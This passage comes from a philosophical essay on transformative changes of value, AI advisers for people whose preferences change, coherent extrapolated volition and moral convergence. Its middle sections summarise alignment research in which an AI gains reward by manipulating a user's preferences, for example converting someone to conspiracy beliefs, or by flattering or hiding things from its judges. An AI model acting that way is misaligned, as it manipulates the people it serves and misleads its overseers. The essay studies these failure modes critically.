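The doubt arises from how decision theorists measure values. They assign one number to the best outcome and a lower one to the worst, then find which gamble between the two Anna thinks is exactly as good as, say, becoming a partner. Her choices determine the order of the outcomes and the relative size of the gaps, but the two end numbers are arbitrary. Her later scores would describe her later preferences just as accurately if we multiplied them all by ten or subtracted two from each, but these changes affect whether the treatment wins. If we multiply by ten, the treatment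 wins in the first calculation whenever *w* is above 1/11. If we instead subtract two, it can never win under Pettigrew's rule, because tranquillity scores at most 7. Averaging the scores of two selves without a common scale is like averaging Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures.

One way to set a common scale is to assume that each self's best outcome counts as 1 and its worst as 0. Pettigrew rejects this because a man could then raise the value of his lemon ice cream just by imagining worse tortures. The rule would also suit awakening poorly, because if the treatment made Anna care only mildly about anything, it would count her mild preferences as much as her old passions.

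Anna could also imagine being each self in turn and judge which would be better off. But according to Paul, people can't do this kind of imagining before a transformative experience.

Pettigrew's solution relies on comparing differences. After the treatment, Anna might judge that her desire for the partnership has fallen by as much as she used to prefer it to an ordinary salaried job. Two such judgments are enough to put her old and new scores on one scale. People can often make rough comparisons like these, but Anna would have to make them before the treatment, when she can only guess how much her desires will fall. If she waits until afterwards, awakening may change how she remembers her old life and lead her to score it lower than she did at the time.

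### Working towards a value

Agnes Callard doubts that people usually face such a choice. In the cases Paul and Pettigrew debate, a person makes a decision and the change then happens to her. *Proleptic Reasons* (Callard, 2016) describes someone who takes up classical music because she suspects that she is missing something. She knows that her appreciation of the music is defective and wants to improve it. Callard calls this process aspiration and calls the reasons behind it "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value the person does not yet fully grasp.

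The student's reasons concern both who she is and who she hopes to become. She may go to her first concerts partly because a friend is going, or promise herself a good dinner afterwards. As she learns to hear more in the music, she needs the dinner less as a reason to go. Callard thinks parenthood often works in the same way. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason explains that future parents spend time with children, imagine family life and have doubts, so saying "let's go for it" is only one step in a longer process.

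Much of the traditional path to awakening fits this description. A woman who meditates for ten years learns a little more each year about what she is pursuing, and can change her teacher or stop. This also gives her more of the self-determination that makes a change legitimate. Anna's treatment would not let her learn as she goes, so Callard's account helps her only if the doctor can divide the treatment into small, reversible steps. It would then matter whether the AI coach or clinic asked her what she had learned at each step or just moved her on to the next dose.

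*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, Wolfson's review of the same book, argues that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but do not want to engage in them. Real music students mostly enjoy music from the start. If so, Callard may not need a special kind of reason to explain why they continue, because ordinary enjoyment and curiosity would be enough. Another problem is that people can aspire to the wrong things. For example, a recruit may work for years towards the wisdom his guru promises but learn only to admire the guru.

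### The Russian nobleman

Sometimes people know in advance how their values will change and want to resist the change. Parfit imagines a young socialist in 19th-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

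Years later, he does ask. If he were a smoker who had made his wife promise never to give him cigarettes, she could easily ignore him, because addiction clouds judgment. But the middle-aged nobleman is calm and in his right mind, and most people think someone in that condition can release others from promises made to him. Parfit suggests that she may still feel bound, because she made the promise to the young man she married, and in an important sense that man no longer exists to release her.

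Most readers probably want her to refuse. But imagine a young landowner who expects university to turn him into a socialist, and who signs a document to keep the land from the peasants whatever he comes to believe. This story has the same structure, but here the later self seems to deserve control of the land, so early values can't always outrank later ones. The difference has more to do with the peasants, who benefit in each case from the self we favour, and with how the values changed. Studying the lives of the poor is a better reason to change one's mind about them than getting used to being rich.

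This suggests a compromise for Anna. If she fears that tranquillity will make her indifferent to Martin's false bills, she can report him before she takes the treatment, or leave the records with someone who will. Either step protects the clients, whether her present or future self turns out to be wiser. She has less reason to order her AI adviser to keep applying for partnerships for her, because only her earlier self would benefit, and that self would be gone.

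### An AI that serves a changing person

An AI adviser acting on Anna's behalf has to decide whether to serve the values she holds now or those she may come to hold. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows that this is a problem for AI training in general. Developers usually model the AI's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of possible states of the world, actions the AI can take, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward function that scores every step. The AI learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward.

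Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the world. The total reward is the sum over time of R<sub>θ</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>), where s<sub>t</sub> is the state at time t and a<sub>t</sub> is the AI's action, but the formula does not specify which θ's reward function to use. They call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every θ that the person could reach, and Anna's choice is a clear example.

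Suppose the adviser serves her **initial values**. It scores each ambitious year 8 and each tranquil year 3, so it steers her away from the treatment. It would still do so when she was fifty, even if years of her own reflection had led her to want tranquillity. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their example is a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging the unhealthy habits of thought that a user endorsed when he signed up. Serving initial values may not even prevent change. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. An AI serving his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him writing poetry even though it made him miserable.

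An adviser that serves Anna's **current values** scores each year by the values she has at the time. If she takes the treatment and needs a year to change, the total over *n* years is 3 + 9(*n* − 1), compared with 8*n* if she refuses. The treatment scores higher over any period longer than six years, so the adviser has a reason to talk her into it, whatever she thinks of it now. Carroll and colleagues give a less appealing case. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the AI loses 100 points for showing him the first one. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and the AI gains 100 points for each later one. For any period longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert him.

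An adviser that serves her **final values** considers only how she will judge everything at the end. It compares 9 with 8 and recommends the treatment. It would recommend the treatment even more strongly if the treatment could also make her easier to please, so that she scored her life at 10. Such an adviser would convert Bob even in a single step, because his original objection would no longer count.

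Carroll and colleagues think existing methods come close to some of these objectives. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly serve current values. Developers also train chatbots on people's judgments of finished answers, which is closer to serving final values and may reward a chatbot for flattering the judges or hiding things from them. They examine several other objectives, with these results:

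| What the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The values the person would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her in harmful ways |
| Current values, but only by means that leave her values to develop as they would without the AI | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Current values, looking only one step ahead | The AI is less capable, and may still use clickbait, which pays off at once |
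| One set of values that the designers consider correct, such as her idealized values | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it may still lead her away from it |

Their own proposal is that an AI should act only if every self the person could become would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. If several policies pass this test, the AI should choose one to which no alternative is better for some selves without being worse for others. An adviser could help Anna sleep if all her possible selves want that. It could not promote the treatment, because her present self scores the result 3, compared with 8 if the AI does nothing. But every possible self has a veto, including any fanatic Anna might become under bad influence, so the AI often could not act at all, as in Bob's case.

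The model leaves out people's wishes about how they change. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness and considers joking a waste of time, but wishes he valued it a little more. An AI that looked only at how he scores an evening of jokes would help him stay serious. The model also can't distinguish good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues note that the numbers in Bob's case could equally describe a change that most people would welcome. Bob might, for example, hate his first statistics lessons and later love them. To tell the cases apart, designers have to judge how the change came about, which the scores do not record. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often do an acceptable job of helping friends who are changing, without a theory of how to do it.

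### When the AI's picture of a person goes out of date

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses simulations to study what might happen if everyone had a personal AI assistant. It draws on Paul and Pettigrew, and on Kanwal and Tran's (2026) view of alignment as guiding how a person's values develop over the long term. In the simulations, a user's values change through chance, other people's influence and her experience of what works in her circumstances. Her assistant keeps a model of her values, updates it as she changes, and pulls her values towards it.

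A simplified case with made-up numbers shows how lock-in arises. Suppose a user's values start at 0 on a line, as does the assistant's picture of them, and circumstances change so that 1 would now suit her best. At each step, experience moves her a tenth of the remaining distance towards 1, and the assistant pulls her four tenths of the way back towards its picture. If the assistant never updates the picture, she gets stuck at 0.2, where the two pulls balance. If it does update, she eventually reaches 1, but more slowly than she would have without the assistant. If circumstances keep changing, she lags further behind them than she would have on her own.

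The user may not notice, because people in the model rely on an assistant more when its picture of them matches their values, whether or not those values still suit their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They conclude that assistants should adapt how strongly they hold to their picture of a user.

Tomašev and colleagues assume in their simulations that a closely aligned assistant pulls people towards its picture of them, and do not test this on real users. They also measure success by how well people's values fit the surrounding society. By that measure, a woman who opposed slavery in a society that depended on it would be badly adapted, and an assistant that helped her accept it would have served her well. They acknowledge that resisting society can be a moral necessity, and do not present their measure as an ethical standard.

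## Whether wiser people would agree, and whose reflection counts

How well people's values fit their society is a poor test of whether those values are good. Many philosophers would instead call a change in a person's values good if she would approve of it after learning more and thinking for longer. Unlike Pettigrew's weighting, which divides a decision among the selves Anna will actually be, this approach leaves it to a self she may never become.

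Anna's idealized values are the ones this wiser self would have. Some philosophers go further and hold that her idealized values determine what is valuable for her, a view known as idealizing subjectivism. This view explains how she can be wrong about what to value even if no moral facts exist independently of people. At forty, Anna thinks she wants the partnership because she loves the law. Suppose that if she saw her motives clearly, she would realize she mainly wants to outdo her brother, and would lose interest. The partnership is then worth less to her than she believes, solely because of her own psychology. But if a torturer would still love cruelty after perfect reflection, idealizing subjectivists have to accept that he is making no mistake by his own standard.

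The test assumes that there is one wiser self to consult. Suppose Anna at forty and Anna at fifty could each reflect for a thousand years. If both came to approve of the calm life, we could fairly call the change an improvement. But each might grow wiser and still prefer the life she started with, ambitious at forty and calm at fifty, so the test would not settle which life is better.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

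The best-known version of this idea for AI comes from the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He wanted to give a superintelligent AI a goal that would not make its programmers' moral opinions permanent. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together. It would then act on the wishes that people shared.

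Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. A Fred who had outgrown his hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the murder among the things Fred really wants.

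Such predictions can go wrong, so Yudkowsky names three quantities for the AI to track. "Spread" is high when Fred might develop in many directions. "Muddle" is high when his wishes contradict one another, as when he would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the wiser wish to the present Fred. He would agree about the diamond at once, might need years of education to accept some other conclusions, and would find the most distant ones incomprehensible.

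Distant selves should therefore have more power to prevent actions than to require them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our far wiser selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot follow. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. He also considers how strong and clear a wish is, as well as how many people share it, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%.

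The proposal is meant as a starting point. The AI would first determine what procedure people would want it to follow, and might then replace extrapolated volition with something else. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on an AI alignment website, explains the motive by supposing that the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence around their own ideals. It might have pursued glorious deaths in battle forever. The article argues that we may be just as mistaken, so we should follow the advice we would have wanted the Greeks to follow.

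Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted future before the AI acts and answer only yes or no. But an American of 1800 who looked at the year 2000 might have rejected it on seeing interracial marriage. Without a judge, though, people might not notice a technical error until it was too late.

Yudkowsky called parts of the essay obsolete within days of writing it, and Arbital describes the scheme as far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. Yudkowsky also warned people against using it on one another. He argued that if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, their friends should accept that answer, because people are bad at predicting what others would want if they were wiser, and too fond of interfering. OpenAI has a similarly cautious rule for AI, which bars it from acting on a prediction of what a user would decide.

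### A wiser self that nobody can understand

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that many people would see their fully reflective self as an alien creature and ignore its advice. Their essay draws on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

In one thought experiment, a version of Anna has taken in every fact and argument, which requires a brain the size of a galaxy. She shows the present Anna her ideal world, where light bounces between countless tiny mirrors and computes something for which the present Anna has no concept. She explains that it is a little like happiness, although nothing in it is conscious. The present Anna could use the same resources to make a world of contented puppies, but the larger Anna tells her that this would be a terrible mistake.

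By definition, Anna would agree with this mind if she went through the process that produced it, but she cannot tell from that alone whether the process would reveal something or merely turn her into something else. The same doubt arises on a smaller scale if a novel without a single false statement turns most of its readers into egoists, and Anna, who is not one, knows that it would convert her too. "Full information" seems to require that she read it, and afterwards she would think it had opened her eyes, but beforehand she could reasonably regard it as a trap.

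One of three objections that critics draw from such cases is that idealized values may be indeterminate. Anna might end up with different values if she read the novel before Buddhist scripture, and even complete knowledge might not remove the difference. If the facts she knows now do not settle whether ambition matters more than calm, learning the rest may not settle it either.

Another objection is circularity. Someone has to decide which kinds of reflection count, and idealizing subjectivists cannot check that choice against an independent moral truth, because they do not believe in one. Anna could rely on her present opinion of how to reflect, but that opinion may be as mistaken as her others. She could ask how her idealized self would want her to reflect, but she needs a method of reflection to find out who that self is. Looking for a method that approves of itself does not help, because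 members of Elsa's cult also think that joining it was the best way to see clearly.

The last objection is that the view makes people too passive. Suppose Anna believes she should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed, and then she becomes fully informed. Her theory now implies only that she should do whatever she would do in her exact position. Yudkowsky noticed this circularity, writing that "we cannot ask our volitions for an answer" if that is our only way of answering. At some point Anna has to make a decision instead of predicting one. She may also reject the conclusions she would reach, because if she learned that long reflection would make her cruel, she could treat this as a fact about herself to guard against.

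These objections are strong against the claim that idealized values define what is good for a person, but much weaker against the ordinary habit of asking what we would think if we were calmer and knew more. Anna's possible wiser selves may disagree about ambition, but hardly any of them would want her to spend her life counting bricks. If nearly all of them would regret a choice, she has a good reason to avoid it, even if none of them is the final authority.

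### Small steps

Defenders of idealization also reply that Anna could extend her trust to the galaxy-sized mind step by step. She could first remove the obvious obstacles to clear thought, such as lack of sleep and the fear of losing her job. The tired Anna has good reason to trust the rested one, who would then choose the next step, perhaps a year of study without deadlines. Each version would approve the next one and could still stop. The present Anna would not have to understand the last version, as long as each version understood the one after it.

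This is a good reply to the worry about alien selves, but it works best for the early steps. Almost everyone agrees that sleep improves judgment, but fewer would say the same of a drug that removes anger, and the later steps raise the hard questions about value that the procedure was supposed to answer. Even sleep isn't neutral if Anna's anger about Martin's false bills depends partly on exhaustion.

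A chain of approvals can also end far from where it began. Suppose each version of Anna loses 1% of what the previous version cared about and finds the loss trivial. After 100 steps, about 37% of the original concerns remain (0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37). The first Anna might have refused that result if she had seen it all at once. She could require every later version to explain itself to her, but then she could never go much beyond what she can already understand.

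In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to specify such a goal precisely. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to work out what is good instead of a list of good things. Christiano thought his version was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to disaster if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

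### Whether knowledge changes desires

A wiser Anna will have new values only if learning or reasoning can change what she cares about for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about whether it can, and usually trace the two sides to the 18th-century thinkers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) describes both positions. Followers of Hume hold that people should correct their beliefs to fit the world, but that desires can't be criticized as irrational. On this view, knowledge can help Anna get what she wants but gives her no reason to want something else. Kantians think that some things are worth wanting and others are not, so knowledge should change desires, and the desires of fully rational beings will converge.

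One reader commented under the article that Hume did allow facts to change desires. A man who wants a glass of gin stops wanting it when he learns that it contains petrol. This is true, but he still wants gin, just as Anna still cared about pain when she gave up fish. The reader's objection about Kant is more damaging. Kant's basic moral principle is purely formal and sets no particular end, so two people could both obey it and still want very different lives.

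Most of the evidence from AI so far fits Hume's view. In the experiments, conspiracy believers changed their beliefs and chess grandmasters changed their methods, with no sign that either group gained new aims. But the conversations were short and the lessons were about chess, so the experiments are a weak test of what centuries of moral reflection might do.

The Oxford University Press article describes one way knowledge could make values converge. Knowledge is useful to a rational being whatever its goals. Superintelligent beings trying to understand the universe completely might discover a God or a cosmic purpose that changed the desires of everyone who grasped it. This is pure speculation, and the purpose might have nothing to do with human welfare. In that case, becoming wiser could make an AI that was built to be kind to people lose its kindness.

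### Learning where values come from

Some knowledge might change values without revealing anything about God or the cosmos. Philosophers call an argument "debunking" if it undermines a belief by explaining where the belief came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

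Evolutionary versions of the argument start from the premises that evolution strongly shaped our values and that it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values matched any moral truth. If both premises are right, our values may be correct only by accident. Joyce and Sharon Street apply this argument to moral values in general. Others apply it to particular ones, such as the desire for revenge or the belief that humans matter more than other animals.

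The local arguments give some reason to hope for convergence. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution explains away our selfish values but not our belief in impartial concern for everyone, since evolution is unlikely to have favoured helping distant strangers at a cost to oneself. If they are right, people who learned enough about their origins would give up many of the values that divide them but keep impartial concern, which they could all share.

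It is hard to keep Singer's argument from applying more widely than he wants. Evolution also explains why parents love their own children more than other people's, and few parents would value that love less after learning about kin selection. Dale and Saad describe an AI that learns to reject tribal prejudice and then rejects the importance of friends and family for the same reason. Some philosophers reply that a debunking argument this powerful would also undermine beliefs unrelated to morality, which suggests that it is flawed.

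Whether an evolutionary explanation undermines our values depends largely on what values are. If moral truths exist independently of us, there is no obvious reason why evolution would have led us to them. If they depend on our attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do, evolution helped to create them, and explaining their origin threatens them less. Even then, a person might give up a value after learning its history. Suppose Anna finds that she feels loyal to Martin mainly because our ancestors survived by repaying favours. She may decide that this loyalty should not outweigh what she owes his clients. Another lawyer could learn the same fact and be proud to belong to a species that repays favours.

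Debunking arguments matter for extrapolated volition whether or not they succeed. Dale and Saad point out that these arguments could affect which preferences count as rational and whose preferences the AI should consult. For example, people might refuse to consult digital minds only because they evolved to cooperate with creatures like themselves. Designers could not avoid the issue by hiding the arguments from the AI, because a capable AI would probably find or reconstruct them.

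### Why agreement may not last

Moral convergence means that people with different values come to share the same ones through reflection. Forethought asks whether most people with power would converge on an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to act on it. Either condition could fail on its own, since a whole society could agree on a false view, or accept the accurate one and ignore it.

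People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but perhaps only because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that people should get what they want will both pay for a malaria vaccine, because neither yet has the means to pursue a final goal. Once technology has cured the diseases and ended poverty, the first may want to turn people into beings in permanent bliss with hardly any wishes left, which the second would see as a catastrophe.

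Social pressure also produces agreement. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Sincere moral beliefs can begin as concessions to power. Groups that no longer depend on trade with their neighbours or have reason to fear them may stop making such concessions.

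Over the past few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, extended civil rights and become democratic, or at least claimed to be. Forethought doubts that this shows a general tendency towards moral truth. If Germany had won the Second World War, authoritarian values might be far more common, and people raised with them would probably see the spread of those values as progress. Liberal values may also have spread because they helped industrial economies grow, an advantage that could disappear once AI does most of the work. One study, which Forethought cites but did not check, found that views on questions such as divorce and euthanasia have diverged between Western and other countries over 40 years.

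Some of the mechanisms behind past progress, such as victims demanding change, may not work for the remaining problems. Slaves, workers and women protested on their own behalf, but chickens cannot. Companies might design digital minds that enjoy servitude and never complain. People who don't exist cannot object to a decision not to create them.

### Superintelligent advice and great wealth

Perhaps moral disagreement persists because the questions are too hard for us. Bostrom compares our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely managing a task they were not built for. AI advisers could find new arguments, expose errors and settle the factual disputes that lie behind many moral ones. For example, two people who disagree about euthanasia may really disagree about whether families would pressure the old.

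Forethought accepts all this but doubts that it would be enough. People with different starting points could reason faultlessly and still reach different conclusions. They might also ask only for advice that takes their main commitments for granted, as politicians do when they choose advisers from their own party. Or they might understand the advice and choose not to follow it. Someone buying her partner a birthday present may suspect that after a million years of reflection she would give the money to strangers, but she will probably buy the present anyway.

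Wealth might make people more willing to act on impartial values. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is *f*(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is the number of pounds she spends on herself and *y* is the number she spends on others. Each extra pound she spends on herself adds less satisfaction than the one before, while each pound she spends on others adds the same amount. If *f*(*x*) is 10 times the natural logarithm of *x*, an extra pound spent on herself adds about 10/*x*, and a pound spent on others adds 1. She would therefore spend £10 on herself and give away the rest, which is half of an income of £20 and 99% of an income of £1,000.

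Billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn. Forethought estimates that they hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at 5%, and that they give away around $50 billion a year. Selfish desires may also never run out. A man who wants to own galaxies for their own sake will want the next one as much as the last. Even people who give may support very different causes, so generosity would not by itself produce agreement.

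### Doubts with and without moral facts

Moral realists believe that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, wiser people could converge on those truths, but the truths might be so strange or demanding that few would want to follow them. Philosophers disagree about whether sincere moral belief always brings some motivation. If it does, people may avoid learning truths that would require large sacrifices, as some avoid conversations about giving to charity. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and carry on as before, like people who agree that they should give to charity but don't.

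Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of people's attitudes. On the subjectivist version that Forethought considers, what is good depends on a person's own attitudes, perhaps after idealization. People would then find it easier to act on their moral views, because those views would be closer to what they already want. But there would be less reason to expect different people to reach the same views.

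Two people who both became utilitarians and wanted to maximise pleasure might still disagree. They would have to decide which experiences are most pleasant, including ones no human has had, and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. Quenching a thirst, solving a puzzle and watching one's child succeed are all pleasant, but they have no obvious common ingredient to measure. Some readers of Forethought's drafts replied that after reflection they would want other people to get what they want, which would bring everyone's values closer together. Forethought compares this prediction to a six-year-old's confidence that she and her classmate will be best friends for ever.

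### Two walkers

Forethought compares reflection to a walk. People who start from the same spot and go only ten metres must still be close together, but that tells us little about where they will be after 100 miles. Humanity has hardly begun to reflect, so people's views may be close now only because nobody has reflected much.

Suppose two people start at the same point and walk in straight lines whose directions differ by one degree. After 10 metres they are about 17 centimetres apart. After 100 miles (161 kilometres) they are about 2.8 kilometres apart, though neither has made a wrong turn. A small difference in how much weight two people give to simplicity or intuition could separate their moral views in the same way.

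Real reflection wanders, so Forethought also models it as a random walk. If each walker takes one-metre steps in random directions, the typical gap between two walkers after *n* steps is about √(2*n*) metres, or about 4.5 metres after 10 steps and 570 metres after 161,000. Over long distances, the gap grows more slowly than it does on straight paths, but it still grows without limit.

A pull towards a common point limits the gap. Suppose that after every kilometre of the straight walks, something draws each walker a tenth of the way back to a campfire at the start. Each kilometre adds 17.5 metres to the gap, and each pull then removes a tenth of the total. The gap stops growing when these effects balance, at *g* = 0.9(*g* + 17.5), or about 157 metres. If the two keep walking, they settle about nine kilometres from the fire and stay within sight of each other.

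The pull also nearly removes differences in where people start. If a third walker began 100 kilometres away and felt the same pull, that initial difference would shrink to less than a centimetre by the end of the walk. Without a pull, a shared starting point keeps people together only at first. This is why Forethought doubts the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. A force strong enough to keep humans together through very long reflection would probably draw in other minds too.

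Stronger arguments for one moral view could lead people to agree, if people everywhere found them convincing. Some experiences might also reveal their own value to anyone who had them. It is hard to be in agony and sincerely wonder whether it feels bad, and perhaps the best states of mind are as obviously good. Awakening would be a test of this idea. If people from rival traditions reached the same state and came to value the same things, the state itself might be causing the agreement, though Buddhist schools still disagree about what the state is. Agreement after an experience would not prove that the experience revealed the truth, because a bliss machine could also leave everyone who entered it convinced that nothing else mattered.

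Other forces would make people's values more alike without making people wiser. Trade and fear of war encourage conformity. AI advisers might do the same by accident, since three rival chatbots shifted people's priorities in the same direction without being told to. People may also converge on several separate sets of values. If each religion or ideology draws its followers back to its own values, the differences between groups will remain however long people reflect.

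### The best case for convergence

An optimist can accept the walking analogy and argue that several forces push people in the same direction. Better knowledge would remove disputes about facts, and AI would point out contradictions that people themselves want to avoid. Patience might also help, because altruists who want to benefit future people have a reason to save more than people who care mainly about the present, and could gradually gain control of more of the world's wealth. But selfish people can be just as patient, and the shift in wealth would come too late if people make the most important decisions early.

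Self-interest alone might even be enough. Suppose the best future is the one in which people have the best experiences, and anyone who has such an experience can tell how good it is. People who sought only their own good would then find these experiences, just as merchants who sought only their own profit helped to make whole countries rich. Forethought sees some merit in this view but thinks nobody should be confident in it. The best experiences might be possible only for very different minds, which selfish people would have little reason to create.

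The case that wiser people would agree is strongest for what to avoid. Intense suffering seems bad to nearly everyone who feels it, and reflection may extend that judgment to the suffering of fish or insects. People can differ in far more ways about the best possible life. Yudkowsky's rule that it should be easier for our wiser selves to forbid something than to command it suits this partial agreement. The rule might prevent a future full of torture while leaving open whether to build the mirrors or the world of puppies.

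Forethought concludes that people are unlikely to converge widely on the right moral view and be motivated to act on it, and places more hope in bargaining. If some people want a comfortable human society in our own galaxy and others want to fill distant galaxies with bliss, both could get almost everything they want. Bargaining works badly between groups that want the same resources for incompatible purposes, and it rewards threats. It also requires that someone who holds the right view takes part.

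### Whose reflection counts

The choice of whose values an AI extrapolates could decide the outcome, because reflection may not lead everyone to the same place. Yudkowsky proposed including everyone alive, and Arbital defends this as the simplest group people could agree on without fighting over the AI. The group includes young children and tribes who have never heard of AI, because they will have to live in the resulting future and ignoring the powerless would be unfair.

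Arbital would leave animals and the dead out of the extrapolation. It argues that if wiser people would want to protect animals or honour the wishes of the dead, they will make the AI do so. It adds that wiser animals might want very odd things, such as to rule over other suffering animals. But the first argument would also allow the AI's builders to extrapolate only themselves and trust their wiser selves to care about everyone else. Arbital's main answer is that other people can object to being left out, while animals cannot. Including people for this reason may prevent conflict, but it makes moral standing depend on the power to complain, which Forethought identifies as a weakness of past moral progress.

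A commenter on the Arbital page argues that giving every living person an equal vote is not an obvious compromise. A rich woman might want votes to reflect present influence, a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children might want votes for future generations. Equal votes would also reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and officials whose cooperation the project needs.

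Suppose the builders do include everyone, and 90% of humanity would, after ideal reflection, want artificial people as slaves. Arbital suggests that the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project should decide whether to accept this result. If they reject it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would override others if given unchecked power. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI would shut down. This protects the artificial people only if the contributors are kinder than everyone else.

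Small minorities can be dangerous too. In one bargaining scheme, everybody compares a proposed deal with a lottery in which a random person becomes dictator. Suppose a good future is worth 1 and an empty one 0, and 1% of people sincerely want a hell that is worth −100 to everyone else. For the other 99%, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would prefer an empty future to the lottery, so the 1% could demand almost the entire future in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting this flaw, and adds that anyone who could not reliably see it, which may include himself, should not be trusted to build the system.

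## Whether the prospect deserves serious attention now

People could let their descendants settle the dispute about whose reflection counts if nobody will be able to act on the answer for centuries. Those who find the subject urgent think the answer may matter within a few decades. Their case has five premises.

1. Advanced AI may arrive within a few decades.
2. If people keep control of it, it could make large changes to many people's minds.
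3. People whose minds change that much may come to aim at different things.
4. What people aim at in that period will steer the long-term future.
5. Some of their early choices will be very hard to undo.

If all five are true, the way AI changes people's minds could make the future better or worse for a very long time, so it would be sensible to study this before it happens.

Forecasts support the claim about timing. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) cites a forecast from the site Metaculus, which at the time gave a 77% chance of artificial general intelligence, on one definition, by 2045. AI systems have since solved problems that had defeated specialists for decades, so there is little reason to think that figure is too high. There is less evidence for the claims about minds. Psilocybin can dramatically alter experience for a few hours, and ten minutes with a chatbot can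 briefly shift people's priorities, but no experiment has yet shown that AI can permanently change what someone cares about for its own sake. The claims about the long-term future are supported only by argument.

### How much depends on each premise

The probabilities below are illustrations, not estimates. Each assumes that the premises above it are true, so the chance that all five are true is their product, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.024, or 2.4%.

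| Premise | Illustrative probability | Product if this premise were certain | Product if its probability were 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI arrives within a few decades | 80% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| It makes large changes to many minds | 50% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| The changed minds have different aims | 50% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Those aims steer the long-term future | 40% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Early choices are very hard to undo | 30% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

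On these figures, proof that early choices will last would more than triple the product, but proof that advanced AI is coming would barely raise it. People who disagree moderately about every premise will disagree widely about the conclusion. An enthusiast who gives each premise 90% gets 59%, and a sceptic who halves every figure in the table gets less than 0.1%.

A probability of 2.4% can still deserve serious attention, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. Part of the case also rests on effects within current lifetimes. The first three probabilities multiply to 20%, and if those premises are true, AI will change what many living people care about. That would matter to Anna and her brother even if every effect had vanished by 2150.

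### A narrow target

The stakes also depend on how good the future would be if nobody thought much about any of this. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war, a restored natural world and very little animal suffering. Even this world could lack something important. Perhaps digital minds do most of the work, and nobody has asked whether they could be much better off. Perhaps the citizens have banned the best states of mind as unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. Forethought concludes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value humanity could achieve, so people would have to aim for one deliberately.

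A simple model shows why. Suppose the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and the treatment of digital minds, and each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. The best future in a thousand is worth about 0.48, and fewer than 2% of futures are worth even half that. One bad factor spoils much of the value of the others, as constant severe pain does for someone with good friends and work she loves.

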